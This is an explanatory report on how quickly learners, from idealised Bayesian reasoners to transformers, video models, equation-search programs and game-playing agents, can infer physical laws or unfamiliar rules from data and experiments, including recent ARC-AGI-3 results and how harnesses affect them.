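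Another participant suggested starting from the apple's existence. A world that followed Newton's laws alone might not contain apples, because living things depend on chemistry and nuclear reactions that those laws do not produce. A superintelligence could work out which simple laws produce life and give them more weight. Yudkowsky defines the theoretical limit on learning in a similar way. With infinite computing power, he writes, one could simulate every universe with simple physics and keep those that contain the observations. This method might well favour our physics over Newton's, but it replaces observation with more calculation than any real machine could perform.

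### The cost of connecting laws to pixels

The learner needs bridging assumptions about the camera, the light, the apple and the file format to get from a law of gravity to a video. One participant in the discussion of titotal's post thought these would take up far more of the description than the laws. Solomonoff induction counts a bit of bridging the same as a bit of physics, so it may give the wrong laws more weight if they shorten the bridge by more than they lengthen the physics. Suppose the true laws take 500 bits and need a bridge of 50,000 bits, while stranger laws take 1,000 bits but need a bridge of only 49,000. The description with the stranger laws is 500 bits shorter, so it starts with 2⁵⁰⁰ times the weight.

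Newton's and Einstein's theories could share most of the same bridge, so its length hardly affects the comparison between them. Its length matters more when either theory is compared with a cruder description, such as a red patch that moves down the screen in growing steps. The falling-ball example shows why the cruder description does better when there are only a few frames. The program in that example takes about 350 bits and each height takes 17, so the program saves space only from the 21st reading onwards. Listing three heights takes 51 bits, so a learner given only the apple's height in each of three frames would save no space by using even the formula for a falling body.

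Whole frames contain far more data than that. A 1280-by-720 colour frame takes about 22 million bits uncompressed, and a model of solid objects in three dimensions can shorten the description of many pixels at once. Another participant therefore thought a few megabytes might hold all the necessary bridging, and a gigabyte of video of an apple falling in a forest could plausibly be enough to find the laws. These are guesses too. Much of a frame is sensor noise or repeats neighbouring pixels, and nobody has shown how many of its bits bear on fundamental physics.

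### Finding the theory in practice

Even if the frames contained enough evidence, the learner would still have to find the theory. The pseudonymous essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a computer scientist, calls everything that follows from some data its "maximum inference" and argues that real learners fall far short of it. The essay compares this to finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The map contains the answer, but 200 cities have about 2 × 10³⁷² possible routes. However, specialised programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities without trying them all, which weakens the comparison. The essay also concedes that discovering gravity may be a different kind of problem.

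The essay's main argument is that a learner must build each idea from earlier ones, as children learn to multiply before they learn about powers. A learner can skip steps only if it already has the relevant knowledge, either from training or from a built-in inductive bias. On this view, a superintelligence that knows nothing about the world is a contradiction. This is a good reason to doubt that any machine could go from no knowledge to general relativity in a moment. But it doesn't show how long the process must take, because the essay doesn't estimate the number of steps and allows that it could be small. One reader objected that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, which suggests that the built-in part of a good learner could be fairly compact.

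LessWrong users tested part of Yudkowsky's story in a 2022 contest. *Contest An Alien Message* gave readers a file of 2,095 numbers, about 134,000 bits, and two weeks to work out what had produced it. An ordinary zip program shrank the file to only 59 per cent of its original size. Readers found a program of fewer than 20 lines that reproduced the file exactly. It repeatedly takes two numbers x and y from the front of a queue and adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the end, with a halving step to keep the numbers small.

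*Alien Message Contest Solution* reports that solvers needed only two days, and counts this as a point in favour of intelligence, but considers the puzzle too easy. The file used a standard number format and recorded everything the program did, whereas a webcam records a few side effects of a much larger system. A follow-up, *Challenge*, used a program of similar length that took nearly ten minutes to run, and said it would be a shock if anyone found it. It was partly meant to show that even fairly simple programs are very hard for people to discover from their output.

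Yudkowsky writes that he would bet against even a Bayesian superintelligence coming close to using its senses efficiently, though not at very extreme odds. His broader point is that Einstein was nowhere near the theoretical limit of efficiency either, and none of these objections refutes it.

### What the apple can teach

The objections show that three frames of a falling apple would not give a learner good reason to believe general relativity, or even Newton's law that all masses attract each other. Simpler rules fit the frames equally well, and the camera could not detect the tiny effects that distinguish the theories. General relativity could still be one of the learner's hypotheses, as Yudkowsky literally says, but the frames would have done almost nothing to put it there. The weaker claim about Galilean gravity is much easier to defend. A learner that already understood the images could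 suspect constant acceleration after three frames, begin testing it with the fourth, and know g to within one per cent after ten.

Real AI systems start with far more information, because developers train them on human writing. A reader of *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* pointed out that the internet holds hundreds of terabytes of text and tens of thousands of years of video and audio. A system trained on physics textbooks does not need to invent general relativity, and it can recognise an apple, a camera and the Earth from the first frame. It could use the video to estimate g, or the apple's size, because it would already have most of the bridging assumptions. titotal agrees that no real system would be as constrained as the one in the example, but maintains that even the greatest intelligence could not make some deductions without the right observations and equipment.

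## Do neural networks trained on physical data learn the underlying law?

Yudkowsky's imagined AI gets three frames of video. Researchers have trained real neural networks on millions of simulated orbits and videos, then checked whether the networks learned the underlying law. A network may predict accurately for new cases within the range of its training data. It may also be accurate for speeds or sizes outside that range. Or it may have recovered the law, in which case a single rule accounts for its predictions and can be used to answer questions that weren't part of its training.

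### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on planetary orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each axis into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide. The network learned to predict a planet's next position very well. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

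Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses, decades before Newton explained them by a force. To test whether the network had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict how strongly the sun pulls on the planet at each moment. A network that had already learned the law should need few examples. Given the correct forces at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system, the network predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

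They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits data, to find out what law the network's answers followed. Newton's law says that force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples the search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not depend on distance. The researchers also tried a crude method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and copied its answers from the two most similar known cases. The search found Newton's law from those answers all five times.

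When a network's answers are this inaccurate, a formula search mostly fits the errors in them. The five formulas are therefore better evidence that the network learned no consistent law than that it learned five different ones.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so no learner could infer from the orbit the mass it needs to calculate the force. This could have made the test unfair, so Vafa and colleagues supplied two correct forces from every test system, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other. The search still returned an incorrect law, m₁/eʳ.

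They gave a similar problem to three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, labelled only as an "outcome". Their predictions for the other positions were mostly poor. In the example prompt, multiplying either of the first two outcomes by the square of the planet's distance from the sun gives 0.0212, so anyone who thinks of Newton's law can work out all the rest from one reading. The law was certainly in the models' training data, but they mostly failed to apply it to numbers that weren't identified as forces. Newer models may do better.

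### Changing what the network sees

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the transformer had failed and got a different result by changing how they fed it the data.

One cause was the bins. Each bin starts out with its own random set of numbers inside the network, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than bins on opposite sides of the solar system, and the network has to learn the layout of space from examples. Liu and colleagues tested how well Vafa's network had learned it by trying to read positions off its internal numbers. The fit had an R² score of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect, which is a poor basis for a law about distance. In a simpler experiment, halving the number of bins cut the error in the network's map of space by a factor of about 2.5, and doubling the data cut it by a factor of about 2.2.

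Giving the network plain coordinates removes this problem but creates another. Small errors build up as the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this by making the network better at correcting errors. It then predicted orbits more accurately than the version with bins, whatever the amount of data.

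Even so, the network had not learned Newton's law. When it could use 100 earlier positions, its internal numbers gave the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When the researchers limited it to the two most recent positions, its internal numbers gave the force more accurately (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

Limiting the network to two positions nearly forces this answer. Three successive positions give the acceleration, as they did for the falling apple, so a network that predicts the third from the other two has to calculate something very like it. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law predicts motion from a position and a velocity. They also had to know to look for force, and the network never produced an equation. Finding the force among a network's internal numbers doesn't prove that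 the network uses it, which is one reason Vafa and colleagues tested behaviour instead.

### Why the simplest function may not be Newton's law

Neural networks tend to favour simple functions. Goldblum and colleagues found that language models, even untrained ones with random weights, are more likely to generate sequences with short descriptions.

A single artificial neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the weights and the constant can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. In 16 of them, the output is the same for all inputs. The other 11 each produce a different function, and no setting makes the neuron output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. A neuron with random settings therefore has a 59 per cent chance of computing one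 of the two simplest of the 16 possible functions, always 0 or always 1. Simple functions have an advantage because there are more ways to produce them, as short programs do in Solomonoff induction.

How simple something is depends on the language used to describe it, and a network's design is in effect its language. Finding how far apart two points are along one axis takes a single subtraction if their positions are given as coordinates, but a table of 49 million entries if each position is given as one of 7,000 unrelated bins.

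The data also matter, because even in a neutral language Newton's law has little advantage over an ellipse as a description of these orbits. The sun's pull follows the same formula throughout Liu's data, so either description needs only four numbers to fix a planet's path. For the ellipse, these are its size, elongation and orientation plus the planet's starting point, and for Newton's law they are two coordinates of position and two of velocity. The ellipse even predicted better, because it uses more of the noisy positions.

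Newton's law is the better description when one rule has to cover moons, tides and planets that disturb one another. Neither set of simulations included any of these, so twenty billion tokens of undisturbed orbits may contain less evidence for Newton's law than a much smaller but more varied dataset.

A network trained on prediction can also retain only part of the truth about a system. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on moves in the board game Othello, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had often kept little more information than they needed to predict the next move.

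### Balls outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, used video, a less tidy form of data than orbits given as coordinates. They simulated balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or fell in an arc, and trained diffusion models to continue each clip from its first three frames.

Within the training range of sizes and speeds, the models were almost perfect. For balls rolling at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million videos had an average velocity error of 0.012, compared with an error of 0.010 from measuring speed from pixels alone. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 35 times higher. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A mid-sized model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

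The law in this case is very simple. At any speed, the ball's next position is twice its current position minus its previous one. Instead of learning this law, the models seemed to imitate the most similar training example. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model could make a slow ball reverse direction. When the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares, a red square could turn into a ball, because the models gave colour more weight than shape.

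The models did better at combining familiar objects in new ways. Kang and colleagues built scenes from eight types of object, four at a time, which gives 70 combinations, and kept 10 of these for testing. When the models trained on 6 combinations, human judges found 67 per cent of the models' test videos physically implausible. With 60 combinations, the figure fell to 10 per cent. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

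These were small models trained only on simple shapes, but later work on larger ones finds related problems. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) reports that even the best models frequently generate videos that break physical laws. It also finds that a model determines an object's position in each frame by about the fifth of 50 noise-removal steps. A physics simulation, by contrast, calculates each moment from the one before. Working on the whole clip at once may encourage curve-fitting, as access to 100 past positions did in Liu's experiment, but nobody has tested that explanation here.

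*Apple-π* (2026) compares scenes governed by one law with scenes in which several laws apply in turn, such as a ball falling and then hitting another. Video models generally did worse on the scenes with several laws, where the speed and direction produced by one law become the starting conditions for the next. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the laws were the same.

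Video models may have learned more about physics than their generated videos show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that the internal states of video diffusion models contain a clear signal of whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the models generate videos that violate the same physical laws. Using that signal better might improve the videos without new data. But detecting that something looks wrong is much less than knowing a law, which would predict what should happen instead.

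### Objects in natural video

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of judgement directly in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They used V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by predicting hidden parts of ordinary videos. It predicts a learned summary of the hidden part rather than every pixel.

In a test taken from research on infants, a network sees two nearly identical clips, one of which shows something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. The network passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible clip, so guessing would score 50 per cent. V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on the IntPhys benchmark, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel. A network that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video scored close to chance. With only 128 hours of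 training video, V-JEPA still did better than chance on IntPhys.

| GRASP test | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported objects fall | 98% | 58% |
| Gravity | 75% | 55% |
| Objects keep existing when hidden | 71% | 54% |
| Inertia | 62% | 54% |

This is good evidence that a general-purpose learner can find some regularities of the physical world in a modest amount of video. But these regularities are rough, since detecting that a hovering object is odd does not require the value of g, or even the fact that falling things accelerate. V-JEPA showed no significant gain over untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the low frame rate was the main cause. For each property, they also gave each network whichever number of past frames produced the best score, which inflates all the results.

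Networks may not get further by observation alone. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, treats this as a real possibility. *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls it an open question whether a system can learn how its surroundings work from passively observed video or must also act on them.

### Programs that search for equations

Symbolic regression aims to recover the law itself. Researchers have worked on it since at least 1977, when Pat Langley described a program called BACON. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), which applies a symbolic regression system to the orbit of Mars, describes the main approaches. Some programs fit coefficients to a fixed list of possible terms. Others generate many formulas, then repeatedly alter and recombine the best ones. AI Feynman uses a neural network to look for symmetries in the unknown formula, or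 for ways to split it into simpler formulas.

Searching for a formula takes a lot of computation, because there are 10¹⁵ ways to fill 15 places with ten symbols. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues made the search manageable by training a neural network first. They used the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals over 30 years. The network learned a mass for each body and how to calculate a force for each of the 465 pairs. A search program then tested more than 100 million formulas against 500 of the network's forces. The best formula had the form of Newton's law of gravitation.

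The formula was more accurate than the network it came from. Orbits calculated by the network drifted off course after several months. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. The resulting orbits matched three further years of data about as well as orbits calculated from Newton's law with the true masses.

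Picking one formula out of 100 million takes only about 27 bits. Lemos and colleagues had already settled a great deal before the search began:

- **Laws of motion:** a body's acceleration is the total force on it divided by its mass, and the forces between two bodies are equal and opposite.
- **Symmetries:** only relative positions matter, and no direction in space is special.
- **Variables:** the network received distances on a logarithmic scale, and the search program received the distance between two bodies as a ready-made quantity.
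- **Operations:** formulas could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

The data were also unusually clean. They came from NASA's Horizons system, which calculates positions from a model of gravity that astronomers have fitted to their observations. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the method worked only because of such assumptions, and argue that no theory can be discovered without some. Newton had to work out for himself the assumptions they made about motion.

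### Language models that choose experiments

Language models have already learned most of this knowledge from their training text, along with the laws themselves, so asking them to rediscover gravity would mostly test their memory. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by altering known laws. A task could, for example, make a force weaken with the cube of distance instead of the square. The benchmark has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. In each, the model chooses input values, receives the hidden law's outputs, and eventually proposes a formula. In harder versions, the hidden law is one part of a larger system, and the model is given the system's other equations.

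A summary of *NewtonBench* on the website Paper Notes reports that GPT-5, the best model tested, found the correct form of the law in 75.9 per cent of tasks, but in only 40.3 per cent of those with complex systems. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so these figures are probably out of date for the best systems. Some of the stronger models did worse when they could run code.

These scores are higher than those on *LLM-SRBench*, a 2025 set of 239 equation-discovery problems. The best system at the time found the right formula in 31.5 per cent of them. Some of the problems rewrite familiar laws in unfamiliar forms, and others add invented terms. The two benchmarks differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the gap how much it helps a system to choose its own experiments.

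Models tested on NewtonBench get a lot of help. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that they are given the relevant variables in advance. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the altered laws also keep their units consistent, which rules out many formulas. If an altered law differed from the textbook version in one of 1,000 plausible ways, a model that had learned the textbook version would need only about 10 bits of information to identify it.

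A test can also supply the hidden law's outputs without measurement error. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses this noise-free setting to test newer models, and scores a formula's predictions separately from its form. The form counts as correct even if its constants are wrong, so a model can recover a law in this sense and still predict badly.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) comes closer to the situation of someone facing unfamiliar physics by putting language models in simulated rooms containing objects such as balls. One room follows ordinary physics, and each of the 14 others changes a single law.

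### Which result does superintelligence need?

| System | What people supplied | Accurate in range | Accurate out of range | Law recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues' transformer | Coordinates in bins | Yes | Failed on a new question, the force | No |
| Liu and colleagues' network, limited to two positions | Plain coordinates, noise, the limit itself | Yes | Not tested | Force readable, but no equation |
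| Kang and colleagues' video models | Three opening frames | Yes | No, though better with new combinations | No |
| Lemos and colleagues' formula | Laws of motion, symmetries, variables, operations | Yes | Not tested beyond the solar system | Yes |
| GPT-5 on *NewtonBench* | Variables, textbook physics, free choice of inputs | Not comparable | Not comparable | In about three quarters of tasks |

Accuracy within the training range is enough for many purposes, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather from past weather, but the argument about superintelligence requires accuracy outside that range. In that argument, an AI designs proteins and machines that are supposed to work almost the first time, and no existing data covers them because nobody has built them.

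Recovering the law is the most efficient way to get that accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee it. Lemos and colleagues say that their formula, Newton's law, could also model galaxies, but it gets the speeds of stars in the outer parts of galaxies wrong unless astronomers assume a large amount of unseen matter. The law is also not always necessary. Many inventions are new arrangements of familiar parts, and Kang's models handled most new arrangements without having learned any law. *Model Discovery Agent* scores forecasts of experiments the system has not seen, which is therefore a more relevant test than matching equations.

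Defenders of the argument can reply that the failures of these particular networks don't limit what better learners could do, and the experiments support this. A crude lookup method with the right variables led directly to the law that a transformer had missed after 20 billion tokens, and Liu's network came much closer after a few changes to its design. Newton found the law with far fewer observations than either. If its first network missed the law, a superintelligence could try every context length from 1 to 100, search for formulas as Lemos and colleagues did, and run experiments to choose between them.

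But it would need some way to tell which attempt had succeeded. If it had judged Liu's networks by how well they predicted orbits, it would have kept the one that used 100 positions, which learned ellipses but not Newton's law. To prefer Newton's law, it would need data that ellipses cannot explain, or a prior that favours rules linking each moment to the next. An AI trained on human writing has both for the parts of physics that people already understand. All these experiments tested known laws, usually with the right variables already chosen, so they provide little evidence about how much data a learner would need in a subject where nobody yet knows what to measure.

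## How quickly can an agent learn an unfamiliar environment by acting in it?

The networks trained on orbits and videos learned from fixed recordings. An agent that can act chooses what to observe next, and a good choice can make many other observations unnecessary.

### Choosing what to test

Suppose a machine jams whenever someone turns its dial past an unknown point on a scale from 0 to 1, and a learner wants to find that point to within a thousandth. If the learner can only watch other people use the machine at random settings, it needs about 1,000 observations, because with that many, the nearest observed setting on either side of the point is typically a thousandth away.

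A learner that can turn the dial itself starts by setting it to the middle of its range. If the machine jams, the cut-off is in the lower half, and otherwise it is in the upper half. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests divide it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

| Accuracy wanted | Random observations | Chosen tests |
|---|---|---|
| One part in 10 | about 10 | 4 |
| One part in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 10 |
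| One part in 1 million | about 1 million | 20 |

A test in the middle of the range gives the learner a full bit of information, because the learner considers both outcomes equally likely. After 1,000 tests at random settings, the next random test almost always falls where the learner already knows the answer, so it gives only about 0.0014 bits on average.

Choosing tests helps this much only if each answer can rule out about half of the possibilities. Suppose instead that the machine works only within a narrow band covering a thousandth of the scale. Nearly every test fails and rules out very little, so finding the band can take 1,000 tests. Another 20 then locate both its edges to within a millionth of the scale. With a four-digit lock, each wrong code rules out only one of 10,000 possibilities, and the learner gains nothing by choosing which codes to try first.

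The learner also needs more tests if some answers are wrong, because a single wrong answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, the learner can repeat each test seven times and go with the majority. It then gets all ten steps right about 97 per cent of the time, using 70 tests.

### Separating causes

An intervention, an action that sets part of a system to a chosen value, can also answer questions that more observation would not. Suppose a drug has no effect. With or without the drug, 80 per cent of 500 mildly ill patients recover, and 40 per cent of 500 severely ill patients do. Doctors happen to give the drug to 400 of the mild cases and 100 of the severe ones.

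Of the 500 patients who took the drug, 360 (72 per cent) recovered, compared with 240 (48 per cent) of the 500 who did not take it. The drug appears to raise the recovery rate by 24 percentage points, and a million more records of the same kind would show the same difference. But the severity of the illness affects both who gets the drug and who recovers, a problem statisticians call confounding.

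If a coin flip decides who gets the drug, severity no longer affects the choice, and about 60 per cent of each group recover. With 100 patients in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out a benefit of 24 points. If the records listed severity, a learner could also avoid the mistake without intervening, by comparing mild cases with mild cases. But it would have to know to look for severity, whereas the coin flip also balances causes that nobody has thought of.

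### What a capable agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can reliably carry out long sequences of tasks must have a model of its surroundings, even if it has simply learned which response works in each situation.

They consider an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. A world model, in their sense, is an approximate list of those probabilities. An agent counts as competent if it achieves any goal made of up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then work out each probability P with an error of at most

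√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof makes the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a gate. One goal might be for the gate to open at most r times in a series of pulls, and the other for it to open more than r times. The agent's choice shows which outcome is more likely, and the value of r at which its choice switches shows roughly how often the gate opens.

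If an agent is at least 90 per cent as successful as the best possible one, and an event happens half the time, the error is at most 0.24 with goals of 11 steps, 0.07 with 101 steps and 0.007 with 10,001. The guarantee is weak for rare events. For an event that happens once in 1,000 times, the bound with 101 steps is about 0.005, five times the event's probability, so an agent could be good at long tasks and know nothing about a rare accident. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need a world model.

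The theorem doesn't specify how many observations an agent needs to acquire its model. It also doesn't require the agent to have found any laws, because a separate entry for every state and action would work too. On a board of 4,096 squares with four possible moves, that makes 16,384 entries. If moving left works the same way on every square, an agent can fill in a quarter of them after a few tries. The agent needs the information either way, but regularity would reduce the number of observations it takes to learn it.

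The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that the rules never change, and that the agent can reach any state from any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment.

### Materials, tools and standards

Some of what an agent learns by handling things carries over to new environments because the laws of physics are the same everywhere. A lever that doubles a force will do so in any country. Copper always melts at about 1,085 °C, so an agent that knows this doesn't have to test each new piece. Strength varies more between pieces of the same material because it also depends on tiny flaws left by manufacture, so two panes of the same glass can break under quite different loads.

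Tools, by contrast, are regular because people agreed to make them alike. In 1841 the engineer Joseph Whitworth proposed a standard for screw threads. At the time, British workshops cut threads to their own patterns, and one maker's bolt often did not fit another's nut. Today a standard M6 bolt bought anywhere is 6 millimetres across and advances 1 millimetre per turn. Software is more regular still, because every copy of a given version of a program contains the same instructions.

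Agreements hold only where, and for as long as, people keep to them. Plug sockets differ between countries, and a software update can move a button that an agent had learned to press. An AI that works mostly with computers, standard parts and pure materials would therefore find its surroundings unusually easy to learn, partly because people arranged them so that others could learn them.

### Actions that cannot be undone

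The search for the dial's cut-off took only ten tests because a jam did no lasting harm. Suppose an engineer wants to find the lowest of 1,000 load levels that will break a certain type of beam. She can reuse a beam that holds, but not one that breaks.

| Beams she can afford to break | Tests needed at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 10 | 10 |

An engineer with one beam has to raise the load one level at a time, because if the beam broke at a high level, she couldn't check the levels she had skipped. With two beams, she can test the first at levels 45, 89, 132 and so on, then use the second to search the gap below the level that broke the first. Even these numbers assume that the beams are identical and that a beam isn't weakened by the loads it holds. An agent with only one planet, patient or reputation to experiment on is in the same position as the engineer with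 one beam.

Other actions change the rule that the agent is trying to learn. Heavy use of an antibiotic favours resistant bacteria, so a dose that cured early patients may fail later ones. A company that notices an attack on its software fixes the weakness that let the attacker in. A trader who buys heavily because a price looks low pushes the price up. An agent that keeps experimenting in this way may learn about conditions that no longer exist because its earlier experiments changed them.

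### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself to get more of some reward, such as points in a game. Early systems needed a great deal of practice. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2015 that a network had learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen and the score. It practised each game for the equivalent of 38 days, roughly 450 times as long as the professional games tester they compared it with, who had about two hours.

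That network started with random connections and no knowledge of objects, while the tester had a lifetime of experience with objects and other games. But prior experience doesn't explain the whole difference, because a better learning method closed much of it. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues described EfficientZero, which replaces most of the practice with calculation by learning a model of each game and using it to look ahead before it moves. With two hours of play per game, it scored above the human reference level on average across 26 Atari games.

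The amount of practice robots need varies over a similar range. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The cube's rules are short and exact, but the hand also had to cope with friction, slack joints and slipping fingers. Nobody could measure these accurately enough, so the simulator varied them at random until the network could handle almost any combination. In 2022 Philipp Wu and colleagues had a four-legged robot learn to walk in about an hour on a real floor, without a simulator. Like EfficientZero, the robot learned a model from its own experience and practised inside that model. Newer robots may need less practice, though walking on one laboratory floor is a much narrower task than most human physical tasks.

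### Games without instructions

The systems in those experiments started with almost no knowledge. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests how quickly agents learn when they already know a great deal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It has 135 games, 25 of them public, each shown as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal.

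The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on expectations that nearly everyone has, for example that objects persist and can collide, and that some things fall, bounce or pursue goals. An agent with those expectations already has a suitable inductive bias.

The designers also tried to prevent learning one game from revealing how to solve the next. They checked whether a single program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar. Within a game, though, later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so what a player learns remains useful.

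Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. The human baseline for each level is the upper-median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An agent's score for the level is the baseline divided by the agent's own count, squared, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels have more weight. Only actions in the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

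When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that somebody solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public set.

### From half a per cent to 81 per cent

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model at the release, with a score of 0.50 per cent. Its original score, measured against the second-best of ten players, was 0.25 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation rescored the models in April against the easier baseline. Matching people on only the first level of a five-level game earns 6.7 per cent, so a model would score 0.50 per cent by doing that in about one game in 13 and failing at everything else.

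The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent by July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, from different harnesses (the software that passes frames to the model and sends its moves back to the game). Faisal (2026) gives the latest figures, which the foundation released on 4 December, in a news article in *ARC Prize 2026*.

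| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

### What the model can remember

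Both harnesses give the model the same games, but they differ in how much of the model's reasoning they keep. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it grows too long.

OpenAI had already examined the effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. That is room for about 42 frames of 4,096 cells each, whereas the 144 successful human playthroughs collected for *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) averaged about 950 actions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

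An agent that forgets what it has worked out must work it out again, often by repeating actions. The adapter score is therefore the better measure of how much experience Astra needs to learn a game, because the standard score also depends on how well it takes notes. Extra reasoning did not make up for the lost memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points above its best score in the standard harness.

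A harness can also raise scores by supplying knowledge about the games, which would make the result useless as evidence of quick learning. Researchers at Duke University built such a harness after studying three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and stayed at 0 on another. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. OpenAI's adapter appears to be acceptable by that standard.

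In the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. Astra's notes in the standard harness help explain its efficiency, since they describe each game's objects, controls and rules in shorthand. In a separate harness that let it run code, Astra wrote small programs to simulate a maze and its guards, and checked their predictions against what happened. If regularities make an environment easier to learn, we would expect an agent to find a short description of it and use that description to plan, and Astra did something close to this.

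The saving in actions required expensive computation. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, whereas the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### How far the game results carry over

Part of the rise since March may reflect better perception rather than faster learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public games. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of these versions, although it had scored only 0.4 per cent on the official benchmark, and people no longer finished in fewer steps. The text versions could not reproduce all the spatial puzzles, so they may have been easier in other ways. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also argues that perception, rather than planning, determines how well systems do on the games.

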